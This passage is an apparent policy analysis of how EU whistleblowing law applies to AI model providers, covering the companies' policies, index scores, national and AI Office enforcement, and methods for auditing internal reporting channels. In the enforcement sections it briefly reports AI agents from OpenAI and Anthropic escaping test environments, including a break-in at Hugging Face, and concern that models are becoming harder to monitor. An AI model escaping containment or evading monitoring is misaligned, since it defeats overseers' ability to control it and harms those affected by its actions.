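The appendix's more serious weakness is its statement that the law may protect people who go public after reporting "internally and/or to a competent authority" without appropriate action in time. Under Article 15, an internal report alone is not enough. An engineer who reported only to OpenAI, waited three months and then called a newspaper could lose the Directive's protection despite following the company's guidance. A court might hold the wording against OpenAI, but the engineer could not count on that.

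OpenAI names several Irish authorities for external reporting, including the Protected Disclosures Commissioner. It mentions EU authorities only in general terms and doesn't name the AI Office, which an engineer with a concern about a model would most need to know about.

OpenAI designates its compliance team as the impartial function and checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a report. AIWI welcomed the team's larger role but found it unclear how independent the team is of the legal department, human resources and senior executives. It noted that the policy has no separate procedure for cases involving senior leaders. AIWI had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the 2024 policy and counted 8 of its 13 recommendations as at least partly met. AIWI therefore has some stake in the new policy looking better, which makes its remaining criticisms more credible.

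### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), but it has since published one. The policy covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks. When Anthropic published the first version, AIWI pointed out that it was explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. Other violations of law come under internal policies that Anthropic had not published.

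An engineer at Anthropic could use this policy to report a missing risk assessment if the Responsible Scaling Policy also required the assessment. The published policy doesn't cover a missing copyright policy or a training summary that leaves out a major source, though both would breach the AI Act. The unpublished policies may cover them.

### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers on 29 aspects of whistleblowing policy, using the Directive as one of its standards. The Institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It scored each aspect from 0 to 10, based on public documents and on the companies' answers to a survey. These are the scores closest to the requirements of Article 9, for the six developers from the United States and Europe:

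| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad and clear scope | 10 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Acknowledgment within seven days | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impartial recipient | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Information on external reporting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

OpenAI's two perfect scores for time limits are too generous, because the limits don't apply to AI safety concerns. The zeros are harder to interpret, because the Institute gave a zero wherever it had no information. Anthropic, for example, could acknowledge every report within an hour under an unpublished procedure and still get a zero.

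This matters most for Mistral, the developer on the list that the Directive most plainly binds. It scored 0.5 on average across all 29 aspects, the same as Alibaba. But Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel. Article 9 doesn't require a company to show its policy to outsiders, though Measure 8.3 of the Code of Practice gives publishing it as an example of good practice. Mistral's low score therefore reflects missing evidence of compliance and doesn't establish a breach.

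The scores have little to do with whether a company publishes its policy. Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, yet its average of 5.6 is slightly above OpenAI's 5.4. Google's code of conduct describes how staff can raise concerns, and the company gave the Institute more details in the survey. Outsiders can check OpenAI's wording against the Directive, but they must take much of Google's account on trust.

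All nine developers scored zero for a secure case management system with an audit trail and for rules on how long to keep reports. Few companies would describe these publicly, so the zeros are again weak evidence that the developers lack them.

A company's written rules are also weak evidence of how it treats its critics. Meta scored 10 for listing and prohibiting forms of retaliation, but it has also enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams. She faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaches it, for instance by promoting her memoir about the company. The Institute concluded that this undermined Meta's reasonable policy scores.

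The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before Article 87 applied, so the scores can't show whether any company changed its procedures because of the article.

### Policies written for California

Some of these policies make more sense as responses to SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which applies to developers of the most advanced models. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* mentions both SB 53 and the AI Act as laws behind such protections. However, OpenAI's policy names the California act and links to the state attorney general's whistleblower page, but doesn't mention the AI Act.

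The two sets of rules overlap only partly:

| | SB 53 | The Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have access to the internal channel | Employees who deal with critical safety risks | All of the company's workers |
| What they can report | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Any breach of the AI Act or another covered law |
| Anonymous reports | The company must accept them | Each member state decides |
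| Acknowledgment | No separate duty | Within seven days |
| Later information | Monthly updates | Feedback within three months |

SB 53 is stricter than the Directive on anonymity and on keeping whistleblowers informed. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy didn't promise the monthly updates SB 53 requires, so the policy falls short of the Californian rules as well as the European ones.

The larger problem for an engineer in Dublin is that a procedure built entirely around catastrophic risk could have no suitable place for a report that the company's training summary is incomplete or that the company ignores copyright opt-outs. Even a report about the missing risk assessment might not qualify, unless the engineer could show a substantial danger or the omission also violated SB 53.

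Meta was preparing a procedure of this kind when it answered the Institute's survey. It would cover violations of Meta's own AI safety framework and any "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk, a phrase from SB 53. Staff could report anonymously. All reports would ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. That may be a sensible way to get warnings to people who can act on them in California, but a report in Dublin about a skipped risk assessment might implicate the Director of Alignment and Risk, and Meta would then need someone else to handle it.

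## Since August 2026: which authorities can check a provider's channel

A published policy does not show what a company did with a particular report. To find that out, someone with legal powers would have to look at the company's files. National authorities enforce the whistleblower laws that require employers to have a channel, but they have no special reason to look at AI developers. The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's duties on model providers, has no express power over channels. It is therefore quite possible that nobody checks how AI developers handle reports.

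### Ireland, Germany and France

Ireland matters most because several leading American developers employ EU staff there. The *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), in the Law Reform Commission's updated text, requires employers with 50 or more employees to "establish, maintain and operate" a channel that meets the conditions in section 6A, including the two time limits. IoD Ireland, an association of company directors, points out that failing to have the required procedures is a criminal offence. Enforcement would therefore ordinarily fall to the police and, in serious cases, to the Director of Public Prosecutions. They can act without a complaint, but they need some sign of an offence, and the sections on channels do not provide for routine inspections.

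A company is harder to prosecute if it has a channel that works badly than if it has none. A company that never answers reports is arguably not operating its channel as section 6A requires, but a single late acknowledgment would make a weak criminal case.

The Workplace Relations Commission, which decides employment disputes, hears claims from workers whose employer penalised them for making a report. It cannot use such a claim to review the channel of a company that has penalised nobody. The Protected Disclosures Commissioner also deals with individual reports, but because the Irish act covers almost any legal obligation, a worker could report to the Commissioner that their employer has no channel.

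An Irish check would have to cover more than the Directive requires. If the reporting person asks in writing, the company must give further feedback every three months until it closes the case. An engineer in Dublin who makes this request and hears nothing for a year after the first feedback has a remedy that the Directive alone does not provide. The channel must also be open to workers of the company's "subsidiaries and affiliates". The Irish act does not define affiliates, but a researcher employed by the American parent in San Francisco could argue that the parent is one and claim access to the Dublin channel, which Article 8(2) of the Directive would not give them.

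In Germany, the whistleblower act sets a fine for employers who fail to set up and run an internal reporting office, but it names no authority to impose the fine. Under the general law on administrative offences, the responsible ministry in each federal state therefore imposes it, unless the state government has chosen another authority. That authority can open a case without a complaint if it has concrete indications of an offence, but this power does not allow it to inspect companies at random. The fine does not apply to an employer who runs a reporting office but answers late.

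France has no specific penalty for a missing channel, and responsibility is divided among different authorities. The Defender of Rights, an independent authority that protects whistleblowers, can investigate how an employer treated a whistleblower, including on its own initiative. It can make recommendations but cannot impose fines. Labour inspectors can visit a workplace without a complaint and check its internal rules. At companies with 50 or more employees, those rules must mention whistleblower protection, but reading them tells inspectors little about whether anyone answers reports.

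The French Anti-Corruption Agency comes closest to being an inspector of reporting channels. Without waiting for a complaint, it can examine the reporting systems of companies with at least 500 employees and a turnover above €100 million, and its sanctions committee can fine those companies. But it examines the systems as a safeguard against bribery. If Mistral meets both thresholds, the agency could inspect its hotline but would have no reason to ask what happened to a report about a missing risk assessment.

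### Slovenia's yearly return

In Slovenia, organisations that must have a channel and authorities that receive external reports must send the anti-corruption commission (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije) data on the previous year's reports by 1 March, so the commission does not have to wait for a complaint. It also receives external reports and helps whistleblowers obtain protection, so it may hear from staff whose employer declared few or no reports.

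If Ireland had this rule, a developer's Dublin subsidiary would have to submit its 2026 figures by 1 March 2027. The authority could compare the returns with a list of employers with 50 or more workers, and ask any company that sent nothing whether it has a channel. It would also have reason to question a return of zero from a company with 300 engineers, although there might be an innocent explanation.

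Such figures give an authority a reason to look at one company rather than another, although they do not show how well a company handled its reports. Without them, the Irish and German authorities have such a reason only if somebody comes forward.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office cannot enforce national whistleblower laws. Its powers over model providers come from the AI Act. Under *Article 91*, the European Commission may request the documentation that providers prepare under Articles 53 and 55, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and set a deadline.

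If that information is insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model under *Article 92* of the AI Act, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the Member States. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure and allows extensive access, including to the model's weights and source code and to anything the provider's own employees can use.

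All of this covers only access to the model. The implementing regulation has no rules for searching offices or interviewing staff. The AI Office could learn from an evaluation that a model is dangerous without learning that an engineer had reported the danger months earlier.

The AI Office may, before requesting access, hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its tests, safeguards and "other internal procedures" for mitigating systemic risks. An internal channel fits that description well enough for the AI Office to ask about it, but the provider cannot be fined for refusing to discuss it.

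Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €15 million for a provider with a turnover of up to €500 million, and €60 million for one with a turnover of €2 billion. The Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the relevant rules of the Act, ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. A provider could therefore be fined for giving the AI Office false figures about its channel, even if the Act does not oblige it to have one.

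The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation, such as a request for information, restarts the period, normally up to a maximum of ten years. A company's handling of a report in September 2026 could still matter in 2031.

### Could a request reach the case register?

If the AI Office asks the engineer's company for its case register, the company could object that the register is not documentation under Articles 53 or 55 and is not needed to assess compliance with the AI Act.

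The AI Office might argue that because Article 87 is part of the Act, running a channel is also a matter of compliance with the Act. This argument is weak because Article 87 imposes no separate duty on providers. At an American developer, the Irish subsidiary may be the company that must have the channel, while the AI Office sends its request to the parent.

The AI Office has a better argument for checking the internal channels of companies that signed the Code of Practice. One of the Code's objectives is to enable the AI Office to assess whether providers that rely on the Code comply with the Act (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Measure 10.1 in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires signatories to be able to show evidence of their processes and key decisions on request.

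If a signatory cites its channel as evidence of a healthy risk culture under Measure 8.3, the AI Office can reasonably ask how many reports about systemic risk the channel received and what the signatory did about them. The signatory could answer from the register without handing it over, or try to avoid the question by citing other evidence of a healthy culture.

Meta did not sign the Code, so it has not committed to Measure 8.3. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) says that non-signatories can expect more requests for information. However, a request about Meta's channel would have to connect the channel to a duty in the Act.

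The AI Office would have the strongest case for requesting records from the channel if it already suspected a breach. If it is investigating whether the company skipped its risk assessment, the engineer's report and the company's response show what the company knew and when. This matters for a fine, because the Commission has to establish that the infringement was intentional or negligent and consider its gravity and duration. The Office could easily justify requesting that one file, but would struggle to justify requesting the whole register, including complaints about harassment or expenses.

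Even then, the company should remove the engineer's name before it sends the file. The Directive's exception for revealing a name without consent (Article 16) covers national authorities' investigations and court proceedings, and a request from the AI Office is neither. A court might read the exception more broadly, but the AI Office can usually tell whether the company acted without seeing any names.

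An engineer who sends documents directly to the AI Office also risks the provider seeing them. If the Commission proposes a fine, the provider can ask to see the file after receiving the preliminary findings. The implementing regulation lets the provider see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential information removed. A few of the provider's outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, but they are not allowed to pass anything on. The Commission may withhold a document only in exceptional circumstances.

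It is unclear how these rules fit with the AI Office's promise not to share identifying information from its whistleblower tool without consent. In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* called for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information, although that draft concerns AI systems rather than models.

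### Enforcement since August

According to the European Commission, informal technical compliance dialogues are the AI Office's "first tool of choice", and the office may use its formal powers if they are not sufficient. It nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU.

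In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes of their AI agents. Uuk reports that the Commission later asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A formal investigation would start proceedings that could lead to a fine, but the Commission can already use its other powers without one.

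None of these accounts mentions internal reporting. But OpenAI's staff had warnings weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, so an investigator might reasonably ask whether anyone objected to continuing the tests, and who heard the objection. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, and a company that ignores its staff's warnings is probably not assessing risks well.

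The AI Office has few people to ask such questions. The unit that uses the new powers had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs of the groups that drafted the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Safety unit and 200 in the whole team implementing the Act. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Christoph).

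If the 36 people were divided evenly among the 5 to 15 providers that the chairs expected to have systemic-risk duties, each provider would have two to seven people monitoring it. They also have to evaluate models and read risk reports, so they are unlikely to spend much time checking whether a company acknowledged a whistleblower's report within seven days.

### Should the AI Office check channels directly?

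The main argument for direct checks is that the AI Office needs to know what staff are reporting. According to Uuk's summary of a November 2026 open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain pointed out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rely on providers' declarations about themselves. The three organisations want the EU to verify such claims, for instance about evaluation results, but their letter does not mention channels. Employees, however, are often the only people who know that a declaration is false, and a company that suppresses their reports makes its declarations much harder to check.

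The AI Office can also question the American parent company, which makes many of the decisions about a model, while an Irish or German authority would mostly deal with the local subsidiary. A single supervisor could also judge all providers by the same standard and impose fines large enough to matter to them.

However, the Directive leaves enforcement to the Member States, whose laws differ. The AI Office would have to judge an Irish channel by Irish law and a French one by French law, and a national court might disagree with it. Channels also receive reports on many subjects outside the AI Office's responsibilities.

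Companies might also object that their employees would write less down if a regulator could read it. This objection is weaker, because the Directive already requires companies to record every report, and employees can already write to the AI Office themselves. The regulator's shortage of staff is a more serious problem, since checking time limits at every provider would take people away from evaluating models.

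The AI Office therefore seems a poor choice as the general supervisor of channels, but it could use its existing powers to ask each signatory once a year how many reports about systemic risk it received and how it resolved them, much as Slovenia does for reports of every kind. If the answers suggested that a channel was not working, the AI Office could alert the national authority, as far as its confidentiality rules allow. A German authority might then have the concrete indications it needs to open a case.

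During a formal investigation, a provider can also offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding under Article 93 of the AI Act, as Christoph explains. A provider whose staff had warned about a model in vain could offer to improve its channel, and the AI Office could then check whether it kept that commitment.

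## How compliance could be verified at a model provider

The Directive does not require anyone to audit a company's channel. Under Article 14, authorities must review their own procedures for handling reports at least once every three years, but companies have no such duty. An auditor or authority that wants to check a model provider's channel must therefore design its own tests.

Published guidance supplies many of the questions and indicators that could be used to check a model provider's compliance. Nowers and Terracol (2025), in *Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, propose 34 indicators of how an organisation handles reports, and 40 more on retaliation, staff trust and resources. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions that help prosecutors judge whether a compliance programme works or exists only on paper. *Retail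 and Wholesale Banking*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes what the regulator found when it reviewed banks' whistleblowing channels under rules from 2016. Transparency International's *Internal whistleblowing systems* is a 130-question self-assessment, intended partly for organisations that must comply with the Directive.

This guidance is general, so tests concerning corporate groups, AI Act breaches or the exact EU time limits have to come from the legal text. In the last column of the table, "guidance" means that at least one of these publications recommends a similar check, and "law" means that the test is inferred from the Directive.

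| Duty | Evidence | Test | Failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each entity that needs a channel has one | Monthly headcount of every EU company in the group | Match each company with 50 or more workers to a channel that its national law allows | A company has no channel, or shares one unlawfully | Law |
| AI Act breaches are within scope | Policy, reporting form, rejected reports | Try sample AI Act concerns against the policy, and reread the rejections | The policy or the handler excludes a breach that national law covers | Law; guidance for the rejections |
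| All workers have access | Staff accounts, contract types, meeting requests | Ask workers of different kinds to find and open the channel | Some workers cannot use it, or a requested meeting never takes place | Law |
| Confidentiality | Access rights and access logs | Compare everyone who opened a file with the list of authorised staff | Someone without authorisation opened a file or could have done so | Guidance and law |
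| Impartial handling | Reporting lines, bonus terms, conflict checks | Compare the handler with the people and decisions in the report | The handler took part in the decision, or answers to someone who did | Guidance and law |
| Acknowledgment | Proof of arrival, copy of the message | Count the days for each report | More than seven days, or no acknowledgment | Guidance and law |
| Feedback | Copy of the message | Count the months, then look for an action and a reason | Late, missing or without content | Guidance and law |
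| Diligent follow-up | Case file | Trace each action the company claims to evidence of it | Nobody tested the allegation, or a confirmed breach continues | Guidance and law |
| Records | Case register, platform export, deletion rules | Compare the register with everything that arrived | A report is missing, or the company keeps it for no reason | Guidance and law |
| Information on external routes | Intranet, policy, training material | Ask a worker to find the right authority | The material names no authority, or tells staff to report internally first | Guidance and law |

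### Who can report, and about what

The reviewer should start with the payroll rather than the group's policy, because the duty depends on how many people each company employs. Monthly figures are better than an annual figure because they show when a subsidiary grows past 249 workers and loses the right to share resources. The reviewer also needs a few employment contracts, because someone who works in the Dublin office may be on the payroll of another company in the group.

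The reviewer can test the scope by checking where the policy would send three concerns: a missing risk assessment, a training summary that leaves out a major source, and a web crawler that ignores copyright opt-outs. A procedure written for catastrophic risks may not cover the last two. The reviewer can also reread rejected reports to see how the company applies the policy. Nowers and Terracol recommend recording why each report fell outside the scope and where the company sent it. In a country whose law does not yet cover the AI Act, a rejection may be lawful, so the reviewer should list it as a risk rather than a failure.

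Access is easy to test by watching people try to find the reporting channel. A part-time worker, someone on a fixed-term contract and someone in the smallest office can each look for it from their own account, then look for the authority they could report to instead. At a model provider, they should be able to find both the AI Office and a national authority. Even in banking, which is closely supervised, the FCA found that some banks had wrongly told employees to raise concerns internally before contacting the regulator.

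### Counting the days

Suppose a model provider's European subsidiary received 24 reports in the year after Article 87 began to apply, and an auditor examines its case register in early August 2027. Five of the invented entries look like this, with deadlines counted under the EU's general rules:

| Report | Received | Acknowledged | Feedback due | Feedback sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
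| A | 7 September 2026 | 9 September | 9 December | 8 December | Both in time |
| B | 12 November 2026 | 24 November | 19 February 2027 | 22 February | Both late |
| C | 6 January 2027 | 6 January | 6 April | 6 April | Both in time |
| D | 2 February 2027 | Never | 10 May | 6 May | Only the feedback in time |
| E | 1 June 2027 | 2 June | 2 September | Not yet | Feedback not yet due |

The company acknowledged 22 of the 24 reports in time, or 91.7%. The two failures are B, five days late, and D.

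To measure feedback, the auditor first excludes three reports, including E, because their deadlines have not passed. Of the other 21, 18 received feedback in time, or 85.7%. Counting the three as late would lower the rate to 75%, and counting them as on time would raise it to 87.5%. The auditor should exclude them even if the company has already answered one, because a report that is not yet due can only count as a success.

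For report B, the table starts the three-month feedback period at the end of the seven-day acknowledgment period. If the three months run from the late acknowledgment instead, the feedback was on time, and the rate is 19 out of 21, or 90.5%. An auditor should disclose which start date the figures use.

The Directive doesn't allow companies to miss any of their deadlines, so each late case is a failure to comply, and the percentages only show how common these failures are.

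Two of the indicators that Nowers and Terracol propose need adjusting before an auditor can use them to test legal compliance. One is the share of reports that the organisation acknowledges within its own target period. A company with a target of 30 days could score 100% while acknowledging every report later than the law allows. The other is the average time to first feedback, which can hide a late response. If a company gives feedback on 20 reports after 30 days and on one after 200, the average is still only 38 days.

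The auditor would also have to take the time limits from national law. According to Morrison Foerster's *After the whistle blew…*, Latvia requires organisations to inform whistleblowers of their initial assessment within three days. In Ireland, whistleblowers can request further feedback every three months, so the auditor would need an extra column to record it.

### When a sample is enough

With 24 reports, the auditor should check all of them, because this takes perhaps a day and a random sample of ten would have a 33% chance of missing both late acknowledgments. The probability that the sample omits the first late report is 14/24, and the probability that it then also omits the second is 13/23. Multiplying the two gives 33%.

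A large group might have several hundred reports, in which case it makes sense for the auditor to check a random sample. If 10% of the reports were late, the chance that 29 randomly chosen reports would all be on time is 0.9^29, or about 4.7%. So if the auditor finds no late reports among 29, a true late rate of 10% or more is unlikely. With 28 reports, the chance is 5.2%, just above the usual 5% limit.

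If an auditor samples 29 reports and finds none late, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of all reports were late, though some may have been. Ruling out a rate of 5% with the same confidence takes 59 reports, and ruling out 1% takes 299. At that point the auditor may as well check the whole register. If any of the 29 was late, this calculation no longer applies and the auditor has to check more reports.

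The auditor also has to select the 29 files from the reporting platform's own list, because a company that made the selection would pick tidy ones.

The auditor should read every file that might concern a breach of the AI Act and sample only the rest. In a register of 300 reports, a random sample of 29 has less than a 10% chance of including any particular report. If the auditor only sampled, a company could answer hundreds of complaints about expenses on time, ignore the one report from an engineer who could not find a risk assessment, and very probably pass the audit.

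### Whether the dates are real

The person who enters dates in the register may be the one who would look bad if a reply was late, and it is easy to change 24 November to 18 November in a spreadsheet. Nowers and Terracol recommend safeguards against unauthorised changes, and records that someone else can retrieve and audit. Signatories of the *Code of Practice* already promise to protect their model documentation "from unintended alterations". The Code contains no such commitment for case registers, but a company that can protect its technical files can also protect a register of 24 entries.

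A reporting platform normally logs the time of every event automatically, including later edits. The auditor should get the log directly from the system, compare it with the register and ask who has administrator rights to change the log. The auditor should then check a copy of each message as sent, including the recipient's address, because an acknowledgment sent on time may have gone to the wrong mailbox.

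If an outside firm runs the channel, its records are better evidence than the company's own, because the company can't edit them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found a bank where whistleblowers could give their contact details to the hotline provider without the bank learning who they were. Such a provider could ask whistleblowers when they received the acknowledgment, but its account isn't neutral if it was responsible for sending the acknowledgment.

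The date of arrival is the weak point in the register. If the company empties its letterbox only on Fridays, a letter delivered on Monday may be registered four days late, making every later step look prompter than it was. The seven-day deadline for acknowledging the report probably runs from delivery, because the letterbox belongs to the company.

An auditor can measure how long reports take to reach the register by sending a test message through each route at a known time and noting when it appears. The U.S. Department of Justice asks whether companies test their hotlines, "for example by tracking a report from start to finish". The board should approve the test beforehand. The message should contain a harmless question rather than an invented accusation, because knowingly reporting false information can bring a penalty and a fake safety alarm would waste engineers' time.

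Automatic acknowledgments have the most reliable timestamps, but they are the weakest evidence that anyone has read the report. A practitioner writing for Corporate Compliance Insights notes that some compliance professionals consider them sufficient, but doubts that this is what the EU had in mind. The wording of Article 9 requires only an acknowledgment of receipt, so the auditor should probably accept them, but should also check when a person first opened the report. If the software replied within a second but nobody read the report for five weeks, the company met the time limit for acknowledgment but has a problem with diligence.

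### From punctual letters to real follow-up

Next, the auditor reads the 18 messages that were sent on time. Suppose that in two of them, including the one in case C, the company tells the reporting person only that it is still looking into the matter. These two messages contain no action and no reason, so they are not feedback, and the rate falls from 18 out of 21 to 16 out of 21, or 76.2%.

The other 16 messages describe actions the company took or planned, each of which should have left a record. Suppose that on 8 December the company told the engineer who had reported the missing risk assessment that internal audit was checking, because two teams had given contradictory answers, and that the company would write again by 15 January. The file should then contain the two answers, a request to internal audit from before 8 December and a letter from January. If the request dates from 20 January,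 internal audit was not yet checking when the company wrote on 8 December.

Auditing a closed case takes more reading. Nowers and Terracol separate cases where the organisation found no wrongdoing from those where it had insufficient evidence. The second outcome deserves more suspicion, because the organisation may not have looked for evidence. For the engineer's report, the auditor would want to see that someone asked the responsible team for the assessment and searched the document system. If the assessment was found, the auditor should check that it was created before the release. The auditor should also read the investigator's instructions, because an investigator told only to check whether the assessment exists would miss that the team wrote it a month after the release.

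If the company confirmed the breach, the file should show that someone carried out the risk assessment, postponed the release, or restricted the model until the assessment was ready. An email telling the team that risk assessments are important does not address the breach.

A provider may also send a whistleblower one good letter and then nothing more. Most of the whistleblowers VoiceGuard interviewed had experienced something close to this. Nowers and Terracol suggest sorting closed cases by how long they took, from under three months to more than 24. The auditor should also sort open cases by how long they have been open, and ask what was last done on each of the oldest.

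The auditor checks whether the evidence in the file could reasonably support the conclusion and whether the handler looked for evidence on both sides. The auditor does not reinvestigate the original concern.

### Whether the handler was free to find a breach

When an engineer at a model provider reports a breach, confirming it will often delay a release and hurt people whose bonuses or reputations depend on the date. The auditor should therefore identify which team would have been delayed, and check whether the person who handled the report belonged to that team, answered to its head or had approved the release.

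An organisation chart shows only part of whether the people handling a report are independent. A compliance officer's bonus, for example, may reward launches that go ahead on schedule. The U.S. Department of Justice asks who chooses the investigator for a complaint. This is a good question for AI developers because few people can judge a safety evaluation, and most of them work with the team that ran it. The company can let such an expert explain the technical facts while someone else draws the conclusion, and the file should show which of them wrote it. The auditor should compare any drafts and ask about findings that disappeared after the release manager commented.

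The Department of Justice also asks whether compliance concerns have ever stopped or changed a transaction. An auditor could similarly ask a model provider whether an internal report has ever delayed a release. If there were few reports, the answer may be no because none of them justified a delay. If several reports were found to describe serious breaches and every model was still released on schedule, the auditor has reason to doubt that the people handling the reports had any influence.

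### Names the auditor may not see

Much of this evidence contains information that the auditor has no right to know. Without the reporting person's consent, only staff authorised to receive or follow up on reports may know who that person is. An auditor who tests the channel does neither, and an outside auditor is also not a member of staff.

The usual solution is for the designated person to redact the file before the auditor sees it, replacing names with case numbers and removing identifying details. The weakness is that the person under review prepares the evidence. An outside channel operator could do the redacting instead, if it holds the files. The auditor can also choose a few cases and ask the reporting persons for consent to read the full files. Where they agree, comparing the full and redacted versions shows whether the redactions removed more than necessary.

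The auditor can also question reporting persons without learning who they are. The designated person or the operator forwards a short questionnaire through the platform's inbox, asking when they received an acknowledgment, what the company told them it had done, and whether they would use the channel again. The auditor can then check the register against answers from the one person outside the company's control. People who lost all trust in the company may be the least likely to answer, so the replies may make the channel look better than it is.

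Several tests can be run without knowing who made a report. The confidentiality test uses an access log to check who opened a file, and the timing test needs only dates.

In a small team, removing a name from a file isn't enough to hide the person's identity. If the file concerns a folder that only four people could open, a reader can still narrow the possibilities to those four. An internal auditor who knows them may guess whose name was removed, but an outside auditor who has never met them probably can't, and is therefore the safer choice for these files.

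Publishing the results carries a similar risk. Nowers and Terracol suggest replacing very small numbers with ranges such as "1–3", but an exact percentage undoes this. If a company says it received 24 reports and acknowledged 91.7% of them in time, readers can work out that two were late. That is harmless in itself, but readers can do the same kind of arithmetic with breakdowns by office. If the group had 24 reports and Dublin had 23, everyone in a Paris office of 60 knows that one of them reported something.

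Checking for retaliation is harder still, because it means following a particular person's career. One bank in the FCA's review monitored employment records for 12 to 18 months after an investigation. Whoever does the monitoring has to know whose records to watch, so at a model provider the designated person would have to do it, and the auditor could check only that it was done.

### Legal privilege

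Companies often bring in lawyers when a report looks serious, and may then refuse to show an auditor the file because it is legally privileged. The Directive does not help the auditor get access, because Article 3(3) leaves EU and national rules on legal privilege unchanged.

*The problem with whistleblowing* (2024), an article from ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, describes a typical investigation as ending with the company using privilege to withdraw or obscure key findings it assumes are commercially sensitive. The article says internal auditors have the right to see relevant information, and advises them to find out when and why their company relies on privilege. An outside auditor has only the access rights set out in its contract.

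A company can avoid most of the problem by keeping its lawyers' advice on liability separate from the case file, which contains the report, the dates, the steps taken, the factual findings and the feedback. If the company wants to withhold documents, it can list each one with its date, its author and the reason for withholding it, and an independent lawyer can check whether the reasons are valid. If the only evidence of follow-up is in papers that the auditor can't see, the auditor should record the follow-up as unverified, which is worse than a pass but fairer than a failure.

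### Concerns that never reach the register

If an engineer mentions the missing assessment to a manager or asks about it in a chat channel, the concern may never be entered in the register, since managers have no express duty to pass it on. A company can therefore score perfectly on the timing test while ignoring most of the warnings it receives.

Nowers and Terracol count transfers from line managers and from top management as separate routes into the register. If a company with hundreds of engineers had no such transfers in a year, it is more likely that managers didn't forward the concerns they heard than that every concerned engineer found the official form.

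The auditor can also start from past incidents. After a model escapes from a test environment or a release has to be withdrawn, people usually write down what happened. The auditor can use that account to look for anyone who foresaw the problem, then check whether their warning reached the register. At OpenAI, an internal team had a warning several weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Not every such alert is a report of a breach, but somebody should have been able to recognise the ones that were.

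Some companies keep other lists that the auditor can compare with the case register. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a promise in OpenAI's safety framework to "track and appropriately investigate" reported violations of the framework. If that list includes a skipped evaluation that is missing from the case register, the report may have missed its time limits without anyone noticing. ICAEW recommends looking at exit interviews and at anonymised information about settlements and employment claims, because people who gave up on the channel often explain why when they leave.

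Searching only the channels where teams discuss incidents and releases, and telling staff beforehand, is easier to justify than searching everyone's chat messages. The broader search would find more, but it would be a serious intrusion and would lead staff to stop writing things down.

Senior people need the same check as managers. In 2024, two former employees of the FCA complained publicly about how its chair had handled their whistleblowing messages, and one alleged that the chair had not kept their identity confidential. The FCA's *Senior independent director review into whistleblowing concerns* found that the chair had not followed the policy exactly in two complex cases. Staff at an AI developer might write straight to the chief executive, who would need to know where to send the message and whom not to tell.

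### An empty register

If the register contains no reports, a verifier has no response times to check and no case records to read. Nobody may have had a concern, but Bloomberg Law points out that staff may also not know about the channel or not trust it.

An empty register is stronger evidence of a channel that isn't working at a larger company. Assume, for illustration, that companies with a working channel receive on average one report a year for every 100 workers, and that reports arrive independently. A company with 60 workers would then receive no reports in 55% of years, so an empty register means very little. For a company with 300 workers, the figure would be 5%, and an auditor should ask why the register is empty.

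The best next step is to survey staff anonymously on whether they know about the channel, whether they would use it, and, most importantly, whether they saw something last year that they did not report. If 40 of 300 people saw a possible breach and none reported it, the channel has failed, regardless of the policy. If nobody saw anything and most people could name the channel, the empty register is probably good news. In a very small office, even anonymous answers can identify people, and an outside interviewer may learn more.

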